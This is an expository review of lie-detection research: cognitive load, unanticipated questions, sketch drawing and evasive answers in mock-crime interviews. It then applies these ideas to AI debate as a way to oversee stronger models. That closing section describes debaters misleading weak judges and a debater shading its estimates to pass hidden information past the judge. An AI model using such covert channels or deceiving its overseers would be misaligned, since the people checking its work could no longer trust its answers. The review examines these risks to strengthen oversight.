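When an experiment fails to show that cognitive load exposes liars, supporters of the theory can say that the task was too easy, that the liars ignored it or that the truth tellers weren't trying. Any of these explanations may be true. But unless the theory specifies in advance how much load is needed, on whom and with what effect, no single failure is strong evidence against it.

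*A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) examined how 24 publications justified the hypothesis. The publications drew on the same set of reasons, but not systematically, so it was unclear which reason a critic should test. *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2023) examined seven of these reasons, including the idea that liars find lying difficult because they must suppress the truth, and concluded that the theoretical soundness of each was variable and unknown. *Cognitive-load approaches to detect deception* (Blandón-Gitlin, Fenn and colleagues, 2014) had already pointed out a lack of research on the mental processes involved.

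Different explanations of why lying is hard predict different cues. If liars struggle because they must keep track of an invented story, a harder interview should make them contradict themselves. If they struggle because they must suppress the truth, they might hesitate or let the truth slip while their invented story stays consistent. If they struggle because they are watching the interviewer's reactions, a distraction could even help them look natural. So an experimenter who measures ten cues and finds a difference in one can probably find an explanation that fits it.

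### The dispute over accuracy

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) gives the most favourable estimate of the whole approach. This meta-analysis covered three techniques: imposing cognitive load, encouraging people to say more, and asking unexpected questions. Fourteen of the studies compared one of these techniques directly with a standard interview.

| Interview | Truths identified | Lies identified | Total accuracy |
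|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive approach | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Standard approach | 57% | 47% | 56% |

The total accuracy of 71% is higher than both the rate for truths and the rate for lies, which is impossible for an average of the two. The totals must therefore come from a partly different set of results, so the table doesn't describe one group of observers judging one group of suspects. Averaging the separate rates still gives an advantage of 15 percentage points.

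Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the analysis mixed two kinds of accuracy. In some studies people judged who was lying, while in others a statistical model sorted suspects using coded cues. A model can do much better than people, as it did in Masip's experiment, so including its results can make the approach seem to help observers more than it does.

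Levine and colleagues also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which makes any alternative look better, as in the first SUE experiment. The most favourable findings came from the least reliable data. When they analysed human judgement and statistical classification separately, the advantage of the cognitive approach was much smaller.

Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied in 2018 that the re-analysis supported their main results. Levine and colleagues had still reported an advantage, though a smaller one, so the disagreement is largely about size. But even the original analysis was discouraging about imposed load. Vrij and Leal give its accuracy for load techniques as 58% for truths and 63% for lies, compared with 67% for both across all three techniques combined, so load evidently lowered the average.

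### Observers who know what to look for

In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) avoided the problem of mixed measures by analysing only people's judgements. They also separated naive observers from informed ones, who knew which cues to focus on.

| Observers | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
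| All | 60.0% | 56.4–63.5% |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 55.0% | 48.8–61.2% |
| Naive | 52.4% | 48.8–55.9% |
| Informed | 75.8% | 71.5–79.9% |

The overall figure of 60% combines two groups with very different results. Naive observers did no better than the 54% that people manage with ordinary statements, so just watching a cleverer interview doesn't seem to help. Informed observers reached 75.8%. A judge who made perfect use of a single normally distributed cue would need an effect size of 1.4 to match that, which is about the effect size for statement-evidence inconsistency.

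This contrast matters more than the overall average because it helps separate whether an interview exposes a cue from whether observers notice it and weigh it correctly. The informed groups' success suggests that some of these interviews did expose strong cues, which the naive groups apparently missed or gave the wrong weight. Naive observers can do well, though, as Masip's readers did.

Vrij and Leal consider *forced turn-taking* the load technique closest to a success. The interviewer questions two people together, interrupts one in mid-story and asks the other to continue. In an experiment by Vernham and colleagues (2014), lying pairs continued less smoothly than truthful pairs, waited longer before continuing and were more likely to start by repeating their partner's last words. Observers asked to watch for these three signs were right 76.7% of the time. None of the signs is an inconsistency,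 so a judge who looked only for contradictions could have missed all of them.

The 75.8% is probably higher than an informed judge should expect in a new case. Researchers can choose which cue to tell observers about after finding what separated liars from truth tellers in the same interviews the observers will judge. A detective has to choose the cue beforehand, and the failed replication of reverse order shows that a promising cue can disappear with new suspects.

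The comparison could also be biased if researchers informed observers mainly when they had found a strong cue. The informed groups would then have had easier interviews to judge, and some of their advantage would not come from the instructions. The best test would randomly assign observers to receive instructions or not and have both groups judge the same new interviews.

Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the overall average by five points, to a value that is not reliably above chance. The 75.8% is uncorrected, and a correction might not lower it by the same amount. Results also varied considerably between studies, so accuracy with a particular technique could be well outside the narrow confidence interval around 75.8%, which reflects only how precisely the average was estimated.

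Mac Giolla and Luke also noted a lack of research on countermeasures. Suspects who have read about reverse order or turn-taking can practise telling their alibi backwards or with a partner. This might remove the cue that an informed observer looks for, and the observer could then mistake a rehearsed lie for the truth.

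## Questions a liar has not prepared for

Repeating a story protects a liar only on the points she has prepared. The office worker and the friend who supports her alibi may have agreed on the restaurant, the food and who paid, but not on which side of the door their table stood. An *unanticipated question* is about a detail like this, which a liar is unlikely to have prepared but a truth teller can answer from memory. An interviewer can also change the format, for instance by asking the suspect to draw a place she has described only in words. Or the interviewer can interview the liar again without warning, after she has had time to forget what she improvised.

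Unlike SUE, these methods don't require evidence against the suspect. They are also meant to draw out inconsistencies, whereas researchers tested most cognitive load techniques on other signs of lying.

### Two partners and one restaurant

*Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested unanticipated questions with an alibi much like the one in *Partners in crime*. Lying and truthful pairs all said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, and an interviewer questioned each person alone. The interviewer first asked broad questions that liars would expect, such as what they did in the restaurant, and then less predictable ones, such as where the pair sat in relation to the front door and how long the food took to arrive. The interviewer also asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant.

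Lying partners' answers matched less well than truthful partners' answers, but only on unanticipated questions. How well the answers matched correctly classified up to 80% of people as lying or truthful, and the drawings worked best. In *Partners in crime*, where the questions were all broad, lying partners had agreed more than truthful ones.

A drawing is a hard test for two liars because each has to show where many things were. Two people who ate in the restaurant both saw where the bar and the windows were, but liars who never discussed the layout have to guess, and their guesses are unlikely to match. The 80% rate is the best of several, however, so a detective should expect less.

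*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) describes a similar result by Sooniste and colleagues (2016), who questioned 232 people in groups of two or four about their plans. Lying and truthful groups were equally consistent on expected questions, but lying groups were less consistent on unexpected ones.

An unexpected question can also make honest partners disagree. In an experiment in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, 98 people with strong opinions on a controversial topic prepared in pairs to defend either their real view or a false one. An interviewer asked each person for arguments in favour of the stated view, then for arguments against it. Truthful partners agreed less on the second question than on the first, while lying partners were equally consistent on both. The liars may have found the second question easy because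 it asked for arguments they believed. A questioner who took the drop in agreement as a sign of lying would have suspected the truthful pairs.

### Describing a place and then drawing it

A suspect without a partner can still contradict herself if she has to give the same information in a new form. Leins, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Using Sketch Drawing to Induce Inconsistency in Liars*, interviewed people repeatedly and asked them to describe a place and to draw it. A truth teller can consult the same memory for both tasks. A liar who has memorised "we sat at the back, near the kitchen" has to turn that sentence into a floor plan, and may draw the kitchen in a place that contradicts it.

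Liars were less consistent than truth tellers in both experiments. In the first, with 80 students, consistency correctly classified up to 80% of truth tellers and 70% of liars. In the second, the figures were up to 100% and 77%. At those rates, the only people misclassified were liars whose drawings and descriptions agreed, so a mismatch was strong evidence of lying but a match proved little.

In *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012), Leins, Fisher and Vrij then examined what caused the inconsistency. According to Masip and colleagues, the crucial factor was switching between words and pictures, in either direction. Asking for two drawings or two descriptions did not have the same effect.

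Changing the question format can work without asking for a drawing. In the thesis experiment in which 150 people described two events, liars repeated fewer details than truth tellers, and the gap was largest when the second interviewer asked about both events together instead of one after the other. But within a single interview, the liars were more consistent than the truth tellers. A judge who read only one transcript could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who compared both.

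### Why the same question may not work twice

Mac Giolla and Granhag (2015) interviewed each suspect three times, asking both anticipated and unanticipated questions. They expected liars to be less consistent than truth tellers on the unanticipated questions, but found no difference on either kind. *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* (Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2016) reports the same result for 60 people who either spoke honestly about their plans or used a cover story to hide a criminal plan. Liars and truth tellers were strikingly similar in what they repeated, dropped and added over three interviews.

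Masip and colleagues offer two explanations. All three interviews contained the same questions, so the unanticipated ones were a surprise only the first time. The interviews also followed one another almost immediately, which gave liars little time to forget what they had just made up.

Unanticipated questions seem to work better for comparing partners' answers than for comparing one person's answers over time. This could be because a liar can remember and reuse an answer she improvised. If she says the table was to the left of the door, she can say so again ten minutes later, but her partner in another room has not heard her answer.

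A longer gap does not always restore the difference. In *Facilitating Memory-Based Lie Detection in Immediate and Delayed Interviewing*, 49 people watched a video of a mock intelligence operation, then lied or told the truth about it immediately and again two weeks later. Both times they sketched the place and described their sketch. Liars and truth tellers were about equally consistent, perhaps because the format never changed and the liars had seen the real place on film. Spatial questions are also not always the best opening. *Deception detection in repeated interviews* (Izotovas, 2020) used the same kind of video and delay with 80 people. Liars and truth tellers differed slightly more when the first interviewer asked them to report everything than when the interviewer asked spatial questions.

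The null results may also be partly due to asking about plans rather than past events. Someone who really ate in a restaurant saw the room, even if she paid no attention to it. Someone who intends to go shopping tomorrow has no such memory to draw on, so an unexpected question about her plan can make her improvise even if she is honest. Bogaard and colleagues had 77 students prepare to install either a virus or harmless presentation software on a university computer. A researcher posing as IT staff stopped them and asked about the presentation they claimed to be making, including which part was hardest to plan. The liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth tellers'. But this can be only part of the explanation, because the groups questioned by Sooniste and colleagues were also talking about plans, and the liars in that study did disagree more.

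### A second interview without warning

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, tried to remove the conditions that had helped liars repeat themselves. In their mock-crime experiment, 48 suspects had to answer quickly and were interviewed again a week later without warning. The 24 guilty suspects stole a wallet. The 24 innocent ones played Tetris, did arithmetic, looked up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and answered questions about a documentary, all in an office with a Homer Simpson poster and yellow flowers on a shelf.

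Unanticipated questions might work because guilty suspects prepare mainly for questions about central matters. Before the interview, the guilty suspects asked the experimenter 215 questions, of which 197 were about central matters, such as what the tasks were, and only five were about peripheral details. Half of the interviewer's 16 questions were then about peripheral details.

| Measure | Guilty suspects | Innocent suspects | Suspects classified correctly |
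|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both interviews | 71% | 89% | 69% |
| Same answer, central questions only | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Evasive answers | 28% | 6% | 87% |
| Same answer, and not an evasive one | 52% | 86% | 94% |
| Factually correct answers | 33% | 84% | 100% |

The interviewers were right 54% of the time. They judged 64% of suspects truthful, so they recognised 71% of the innocent suspects but only 40% of the guilty ones.

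In Masip and colleagues' study, liars were more consistent on peripheral questions (76%) than on central ones (67%). The researchers had expected the opposite, since the liars had prepared their peripheral answers least. One possible reason is that people remember an answer well when they have to invent it under pressure. If so, a liar who is asked an unexpected question can settle on an answer and repeat it even a week later.

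The design can't show which part of the procedure made the liars inconsistent, because every suspect faced the time pressure, the peripheral questions and the unannounced second interview. The guilty and innocent suspects also came from different classes and took part in different weeks, and each interviewer saw only guilty or only innocent suspects. The interviewers followed the same script and did not know who was guilty, but a difference between interviewers could still have looked like a difference between liars and truth tellers.

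### "I don't remember"

Evasive answers identified far more suspects than inconsistency did. Masip and colleagues counted an answer as evasive if it contained no relevant information, such as "I don't know", or "there was no poster" when there was one. Evasive answers were nearly five times as common among guilty suspects as among innocent ones (28% against 6%), while changed answers were two to three times as common (29% against 11%).

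Contradicting oneself and declining to answer are alternative cues. A liar who lacks an answer can invent one and risk giving a different one later, or can decline to answer, which is easy to repeat. A judge who looks only for contradictions therefore rewards liars who decline to answer.

Suppose a suspect gives the same informative answer both times to 10 of the 16 questions, changes two answers, and says "I don't remember" both times to the other four. An ordinary consistency score counts repeated evasions as consistent, so the suspect scores 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, close to the average of 89% for innocent suspects. If repeated evasions count against the suspect, the score is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. That is well below the cut-off of about 73% that best separated the two groups, and lower than any innocent suspect scored.

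Masip and colleagues also tried leaving the repeated evasions out of the calculation. Consistency then classified 67% of suspects correctly, no better than before, so the improvement to 94% came from treating evasion as a sign of lying. Evasive answers alone classified 42 of the 48 suspects correctly, and adding inconsistency raised that to only 45.

Other researchers have found that liars say less when a question surprises them. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, 40 truth tellers performed five tasks in a room, while 40 liars watched the room through a window and then claimed to have performed the tasks. The interviewer followed each expected question with a related, unexpected one that required a different perspective in space or time. Bogaard and colleagues report that the liars gave fewer visual and spatial details in response to the unexpected questions than to the expected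 ones. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found that children's willingness to answer unanticipated questions distinguished liars from truth tellers. But adults who watched the children answer these questions were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched them answer anticipated ones.

### Readers with different instructions

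Masip's high classification rates came from a statistical model, so in 2018 Masip and colleagues tested whether people could match them. They gave transcripts of the same interviews to 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers. Each person judged 12 suspects, half of them guilty, and saw each suspect's two answers to a question side by side. Most groups were told to count a particular cue, work out a percentage and compare it with a cut-off. One group had no instructions, and another had a list of the correct answers.

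| What readers did | Accuracy, students | Accuracy, police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Counted consistent answers | 65% | 60% |
| Counted consistent answers to central questions | 74% | 72% |
| Used their own judgement | 76% | 77% |
| Counted evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Counted answers that were consistent and not evasive | 88% | 93% |
| Checked answers against the facts | 99% | 99% |

Students and officers did equally well, and the pattern was the same among the 93 officers with at least 15 years' experience.

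Readers who counted every consistent answer did worse than readers who had no instructions. Counting consistency led them to disbelieve innocent suspects who had changed a peripheral detail, and they found more such changes than the original coders had. The uninstructed readers also relied on consistency (90% gave it as a reason), but 35% mentioned that suspects did not know the answers and 52% mentioned doubt or a lack of confidence. Telling people to use one cue can make them less accurate if it stops them from using a better one.

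The high scores in the other counting groups show that people can apply the rule, but not that it would work on new suspects. The cut-offs came from the same 48 suspects whose transcripts the readers judged, and all the officers read transcripts from the same 12 suspects. If a rule separates these suspects well, anyone who counts correctly will too.

The uninstructed readers had no cut-off, so their 76% accuracy is more informative about human judgement. They still had the two interviews laid out line by line, which an interviewer rarely has. They could also have noticed that the six innocent suspects gave similar answers to one another. Only 15% of the uninstructed students said they had used this clue, and accuracy among the rest was still 75%, although some of them may have used it without saying so.

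### Judging during the interview and afterwards

Because Masip's interviewers and readers differed, it is unclear whether anyone can detect lies with unanticipated questions while asking them. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested this with 60 people who had moved boxes between two rooms on a campus and 60 who only pretended to have done so. Ten trained interviewers asked everyone five general questions. They then asked each person five more, which were either general, about how the person had planned the task, or about space and time. The space and time questions included a request to tell the story in reverse. Afterwards, 111 visitors to a university open day read some of the transcripts.

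| Last five questions | Interviewers' accuracy | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General | 48% | 52% |
| Planning | 50% | 58% |
| Space and time | 65% | 68% |

When the unanticipated questions were about space and time, interviewers and transcript readers were about equally accurate. These results fit a modest benefit for both groups at least as well as a benefit for readers alone. Parkhouse and Ormerod concluded that the benefits of unanticipated questions appear limited to judgements made after the interview, because only the readers did significantly better than chance, but this seems too strong for questions about space and time. There were only 40 interviews of this type, so the 95% confidence interval for the interviewers' accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. The readers gave 222 verdicts, although on only 20 transcripts.

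These results count more clearly against the usual explanation of why the method works, which is that unanticipated questions increase mental effort for liars but not for truth tellers. Both groups found these questions harder than the general ones, by about the same amount. Liars may do worse on questions about space and time because they have no memory to consult, however hard they try. It is unclear what the readers noticed, since a computer count of words about sensations, places, times, emotions and thoughts showed no sign that unanticipated questions made liars and truth tellers differ more.

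### Liars who know what is coming

Interviewers who often use the same method will find it hard to keep surprising liars. In another experiment in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, 144 people visited a restaurant for either 10 minutes or 30 seconds and later used it as an alibi. They had to draw it in both interviews. Some of the liars learned about the drawing task before they committed their mock crime, so they could study the room with that task in mind.

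Only the liars who had been warned included more details in their drawings than the truth tellers, both obvious details and ones that most people would overlook. A judge who expects truthful accounts to be more detailed would have found these liars the most convincing people in the experiment.

Even the liars who had no warning were as consistent as the truth tellers, probably because they had all been inside the restaurant. A real suspect can be just as consistent by describing a genuine visit from another day. The suspect would remember the layout, so the interviewer would have to ask about something specific to the evening in question, such as which tables were occupied.

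Liars who knew that Masip's interviewers counted evasions could also adapt by guessing instead of saying "I don't remember", and by writing down their guesses in case of a second interview. Masip and colleagues point out that liars already gave more evasive answers than truth-tellers in the first interview, so that cue doesn't depend on a surprise second one. But no one in the experiment had any reason to avoid evasive answers in particular, and the researchers acknowledge that countermeasures still need to be tested.

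### How far a scripted interview generalises

Both of Masip's studies come from one research group and use the same 48 suspects. The researchers consider it premature to use the procedure in real cases, and they accept that their statistical check of the model cannot replace testing it on a new sample.

The guilty suspects in the experiment also knew unusually little about the innocent tasks, because they had never performed them and had learned only what they thought to ask about. The questions had short, definite answers, and the researchers had chosen peripheral details that people in a preliminary study remembered fairly well. An honest suspect whom the police question months later, or one with a poor memory, will say "I don't know" far more often. Suppose honest people evade 25% of the questions and liars 40%. Liars are then only 1.6 times as likely as honest people to evade a question,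 compared with nearly five times in the experiment. The best cut-off would also change, and an interviewer with a single suspect could not work out the new one.

The interviewer needs to know something about the alibi to choose questions that an honest person could answer. Masip and colleagues suggest that if a suspect claims to have been at a public event, the police could first ask other people who attended what they noticed. But the police could then check the suspect's answers against what these people said, which is a test of statement-evidence inconsistency. In the experiment, that test classified every suspect correctly. Guilty suspects answered at most 53% of the questions correctly, and innocent suspects answered at least 65% correctly.

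Without such knowledge, an interviewer can still count changed and evasive answers, but may misread them. Suppose the interviewer wrongly believes there was a poster in the office and asks which wall it was on. An honest suspect will say there was no poster, and the interviewer will record that answer as an evasion.

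## What questioning can reveal in an AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers could train the systems by rewarding the one that wins.

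In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) compare training AI through debate to how the program AlphaZero learned the board game Go. No human player could have told AlphaZero which moves to make, but it reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, because it is easy to check who has won a finished game. In a debate, the judge's verdict takes the place of the final score.

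Training on these verdicts helps only if the right answer tends to win. The hope is that a lie is easier to refute than to maintain. A system arguing for a false answer has to defend every part of its case, while its opponent needs to find only one part that fails.

### Who asks the questions

Suppose two systems debate whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease. The one arguing that it is safe cites a trial that included such patients, but doesn't mention that the trial admitted only those with mild disease.

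The judge could ask how ill the patients were, but a judge who knows little about drug trials may not think to ask. The debater can also reread everything it has said before answering, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

The opponent could ask the questions instead. It knows as much as the debater, so it can ask directly about the severity of the disease. But the debater can still make its answer consistent with the transcript.

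Either of them could also put the question to a separate copy of the debater that has no record of the debate. If they ask this copy which patients the trial admitted and it answers "mild cases only", the judge learns what the debater left out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, which they define as letting the debaters and the judge question independent copies that cannot communicate. With a language model, this can be as simple as deleting the earlier messages from the model's input. The idea is that the copies have to give consistent answers, which may make lying harder, as it does when police question two partners in separate rooms.

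Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. In theory, ordinary debate lets a judge settle problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE), and cross-examination extends this to problems whose solutions may be far too long for any judge to read (NEXP). These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Checking one step out of a thousand

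Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *doubly-efficient debate* for debaters with realistic limits. In this protocol, an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does much less.

Suppose the question is whether a building's foundations can carry its weight, and the answer requires a calculation with 1,000 steps. Debater A says they can, and writes out every step. Debater B repeats the calculation and says there is an error in step 617, which adds the results of steps 590 and 616. The judge looks up those results, 4,210 and 1,385, and adds them. The total is 5,595, but A wrote 5,695, so A loses. If A had written 5,595, B would have lost for claiming an error that did not exist.

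The judge reads only three of the 1,000 steps, and a calculation ten times as long would barely add to the judge's work. Three steps are enough because a wrong final answer requires at least one step that doesn't follow from the results it uses, and an honest opponent can find that step by doing the calculation once. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no faulty step to name. B also has to name the step where the error was made. Step 618 may use the wrong total correctly, and B would then lose by choosing it.

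Without cross-examination, the debaters have to search for the error together. A gives the intermediate result at the calculation's midpoint, B says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on smaller and smaller pieces. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 steps. The version with cross-examination is simpler because the judge can look up individual steps in A's record, so nobody needs to question a copy of A. This works because A commits to every step before learning which one B will dispute.

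Step 617 is a within-statement inconsistency, since A's total conflicts with A's own figures. In a suspect's story, such an inconsistency is only weak evidence of lying. Here it settles the debate, because the judge doesn't have to decide whether A lied or made a mistake. One wrong step is enough for A to lose, however fluently it argues. A can lose even with the right answer, if two of its errors cancel out.

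A judge is probably right to ignore fluency, because a clear argument is poor evidence that the model making it would agree with it outside the debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions and were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. But their arguments against those beliefs scored higher for quality in paired comparisons, especially for clarity and relevance.

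Many tasks include steps that call for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and people may disagree about which studies have them. Debater A therefore has to state how likely a human rater is to see a flaw in a particular study, say 75%. If debater B disputes that figure, human raters assess the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

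In this version, random numbers decide how uncertain steps turn out. The protocol gets each one by combining a number from a copy of A with a number from a copy of B. Neither copy has access to the other's number, so neither side can rig the result. The right side wins at least 60% of the time, and a judge can raise that figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would take about 20 million ratings, even if rating errors don't grow as they pass through the calculation. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, that a person could in principle check the whole argument by reading it, and that an honest opponent can find the flaw, which isn't possible for every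 argument.

A judge may reach the correct verdict and still miss something. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note that A's estimates only have to be approximately right, so A could shade each one slightly in a chosen direction, still win, and use the pattern to convey information unrelated to the question. They propose checking whether A's estimates keep differing from human judgement over many rounds. This is closer to how a detective uses inconsistency, because each discrepancy would be acceptable alone and only the accumulation is suspicious. But their analysis is mathematical, and the check compares A's estimates with human judgement, not with A's other statements.

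### When the judge asks the questions

In most experiments with real models, the judge reads a whole debate and forms an overall opinion, as a juror does. The early experiments used models that are far out of date, but they include the most direct test of a judge asking questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had pairs of AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the stories. A tool marked each quotation the debaters used as verified if it matched the text. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI model that argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one.

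| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In some of the debates, human judges could comment after each round and question either debater. They were no more accurate than judges who read a finished debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. But if the 953 test verdicts were split equally among the four formats tested on people, the data could not rule out a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

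The judges' mistakes suggest why questions might not help. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. It is hard to know what to ask about a story you haven't read. In debate, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A judge can't easily make up for that by asking questions, because the judge doesn't know what evidence the debater has overlooked.

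The verified quotations also gave judges evidence that didn't depend on trusting a debater. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. Much of what judges could learn in these debates therefore came from statement-evidence inconsistency, which is also the most useful kind of inconsistency for detecting lies by human suspects.

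*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. It helped one weaker judge slightly and made no significant difference to another. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on text questions.

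Consultancy is the closest of these formats to a police interview, but it did little to protect the judge from being misled. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Reducing the interaction from three rounds to one, which left less room for questions, made no significant difference.

This doesn't show that questioning is useless. Debate adds an opponent and removes the judge's questions, so comparing it with consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of questioning. Kenton and colleagues left out debates with questions from the judge because Khan's group had found no benefit, and they listed cross-examination as future work.

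### Judges who check and judges who invent

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a better idea of when an opponent's objection helps. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another instance of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

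The table shows how much the judge's score changed when there was a critic. The score, called macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
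|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effects of these conditions from those of general differences in ability. They also used an AI model to classify the judges' behaviour, and no human checked its classifications.

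One successful debate resembled the dispute over step 617. The task was to produce a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. A judge working without a critic reran the examples from the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum, and the judge worked through a new case and found the error.

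In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Judges also invented errors. In one case, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge rejected the program for a supposed bug in one line, which the line before it prevented. To support this, the judge traced the same example twice and got two different results, both wrong, which was the clearest contradiction in the debate.

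In the cases that Elasky and colleagues sampled, judges tended to make up counterexamples that overrode two correct debaters. The judge's instructions may have encouraged this, because they told it to be sceptical of the proposer and to verify the solution independently. Simpler instructions without these directions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score by 8.2 points when there was no critic but barely changed it in debate, which cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. But the same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted.

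The critics fell well short of the ideal opponent in doubly-efficient debate, who always finds the faulty step. Depending on the pairing, they endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions. They rarely objected to correct solutions to the puzzles, but on programming problems they objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of debates, often because they had traced the code incorrectly. One critic repeated its faulty trace after the proposer had pointed out the mistake.

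Checking against facts also requires correct facts. While preparing another set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found flaws in 646. One task asked for a value for each day in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten values and the judge approved, but the automatic test required nine, so both solutions failed. In an earlier experiment with the unrepaired tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers attribute this mainly to flaws in the tasks.

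Later rounds of debate added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If debaters with wrong answers were exposing themselves by contradicting their earlier statements, the later rounds should have helped the judges. But nobody was questioning the debaters in a way designed to draw out contradictions. In a preliminary test with one model, Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions and found no significant effect on accuracy.

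### People, AI judges and what they already believe

A good objection may not be enough to correct a judge who starts with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across several formats, about half of whom started with a false general belief. For example, someone might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 would then debate a related claim about American aviation policy in the 1970s.

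Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so it isn't reliably above chance. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Final accuracy after debate wasn't reliably higher than after consultancy.

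Among AI judges given no added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts already, so they had little to gain from a debate and could be talked out of a correct answer.

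Carro and colleagues compare their findings with those of Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also grouped human and AI judges by their prior beliefs. In that study, debate did better than consultancy, and AI judges with assigned personas were more accurate than both human judges and AI judges without personas. The human judges improved less than Carro's, but they started out more accurate.

Combining several verdicts helped people more than it helped AI judges. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In three-member panels of copies of one AI model, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's verdict in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a lone incorrect judge. Asking copies to discuss a debate may therefore reinforce an error that most of them share.

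People probably didn't improve by catching debaters contradicting themselves. Nobody questioned the debaters, and there were fewer inconsistencies to notice because the researchers had told each debater to keep to a single coherent line of reasoning, so that the two sides would not drift towards the same position.

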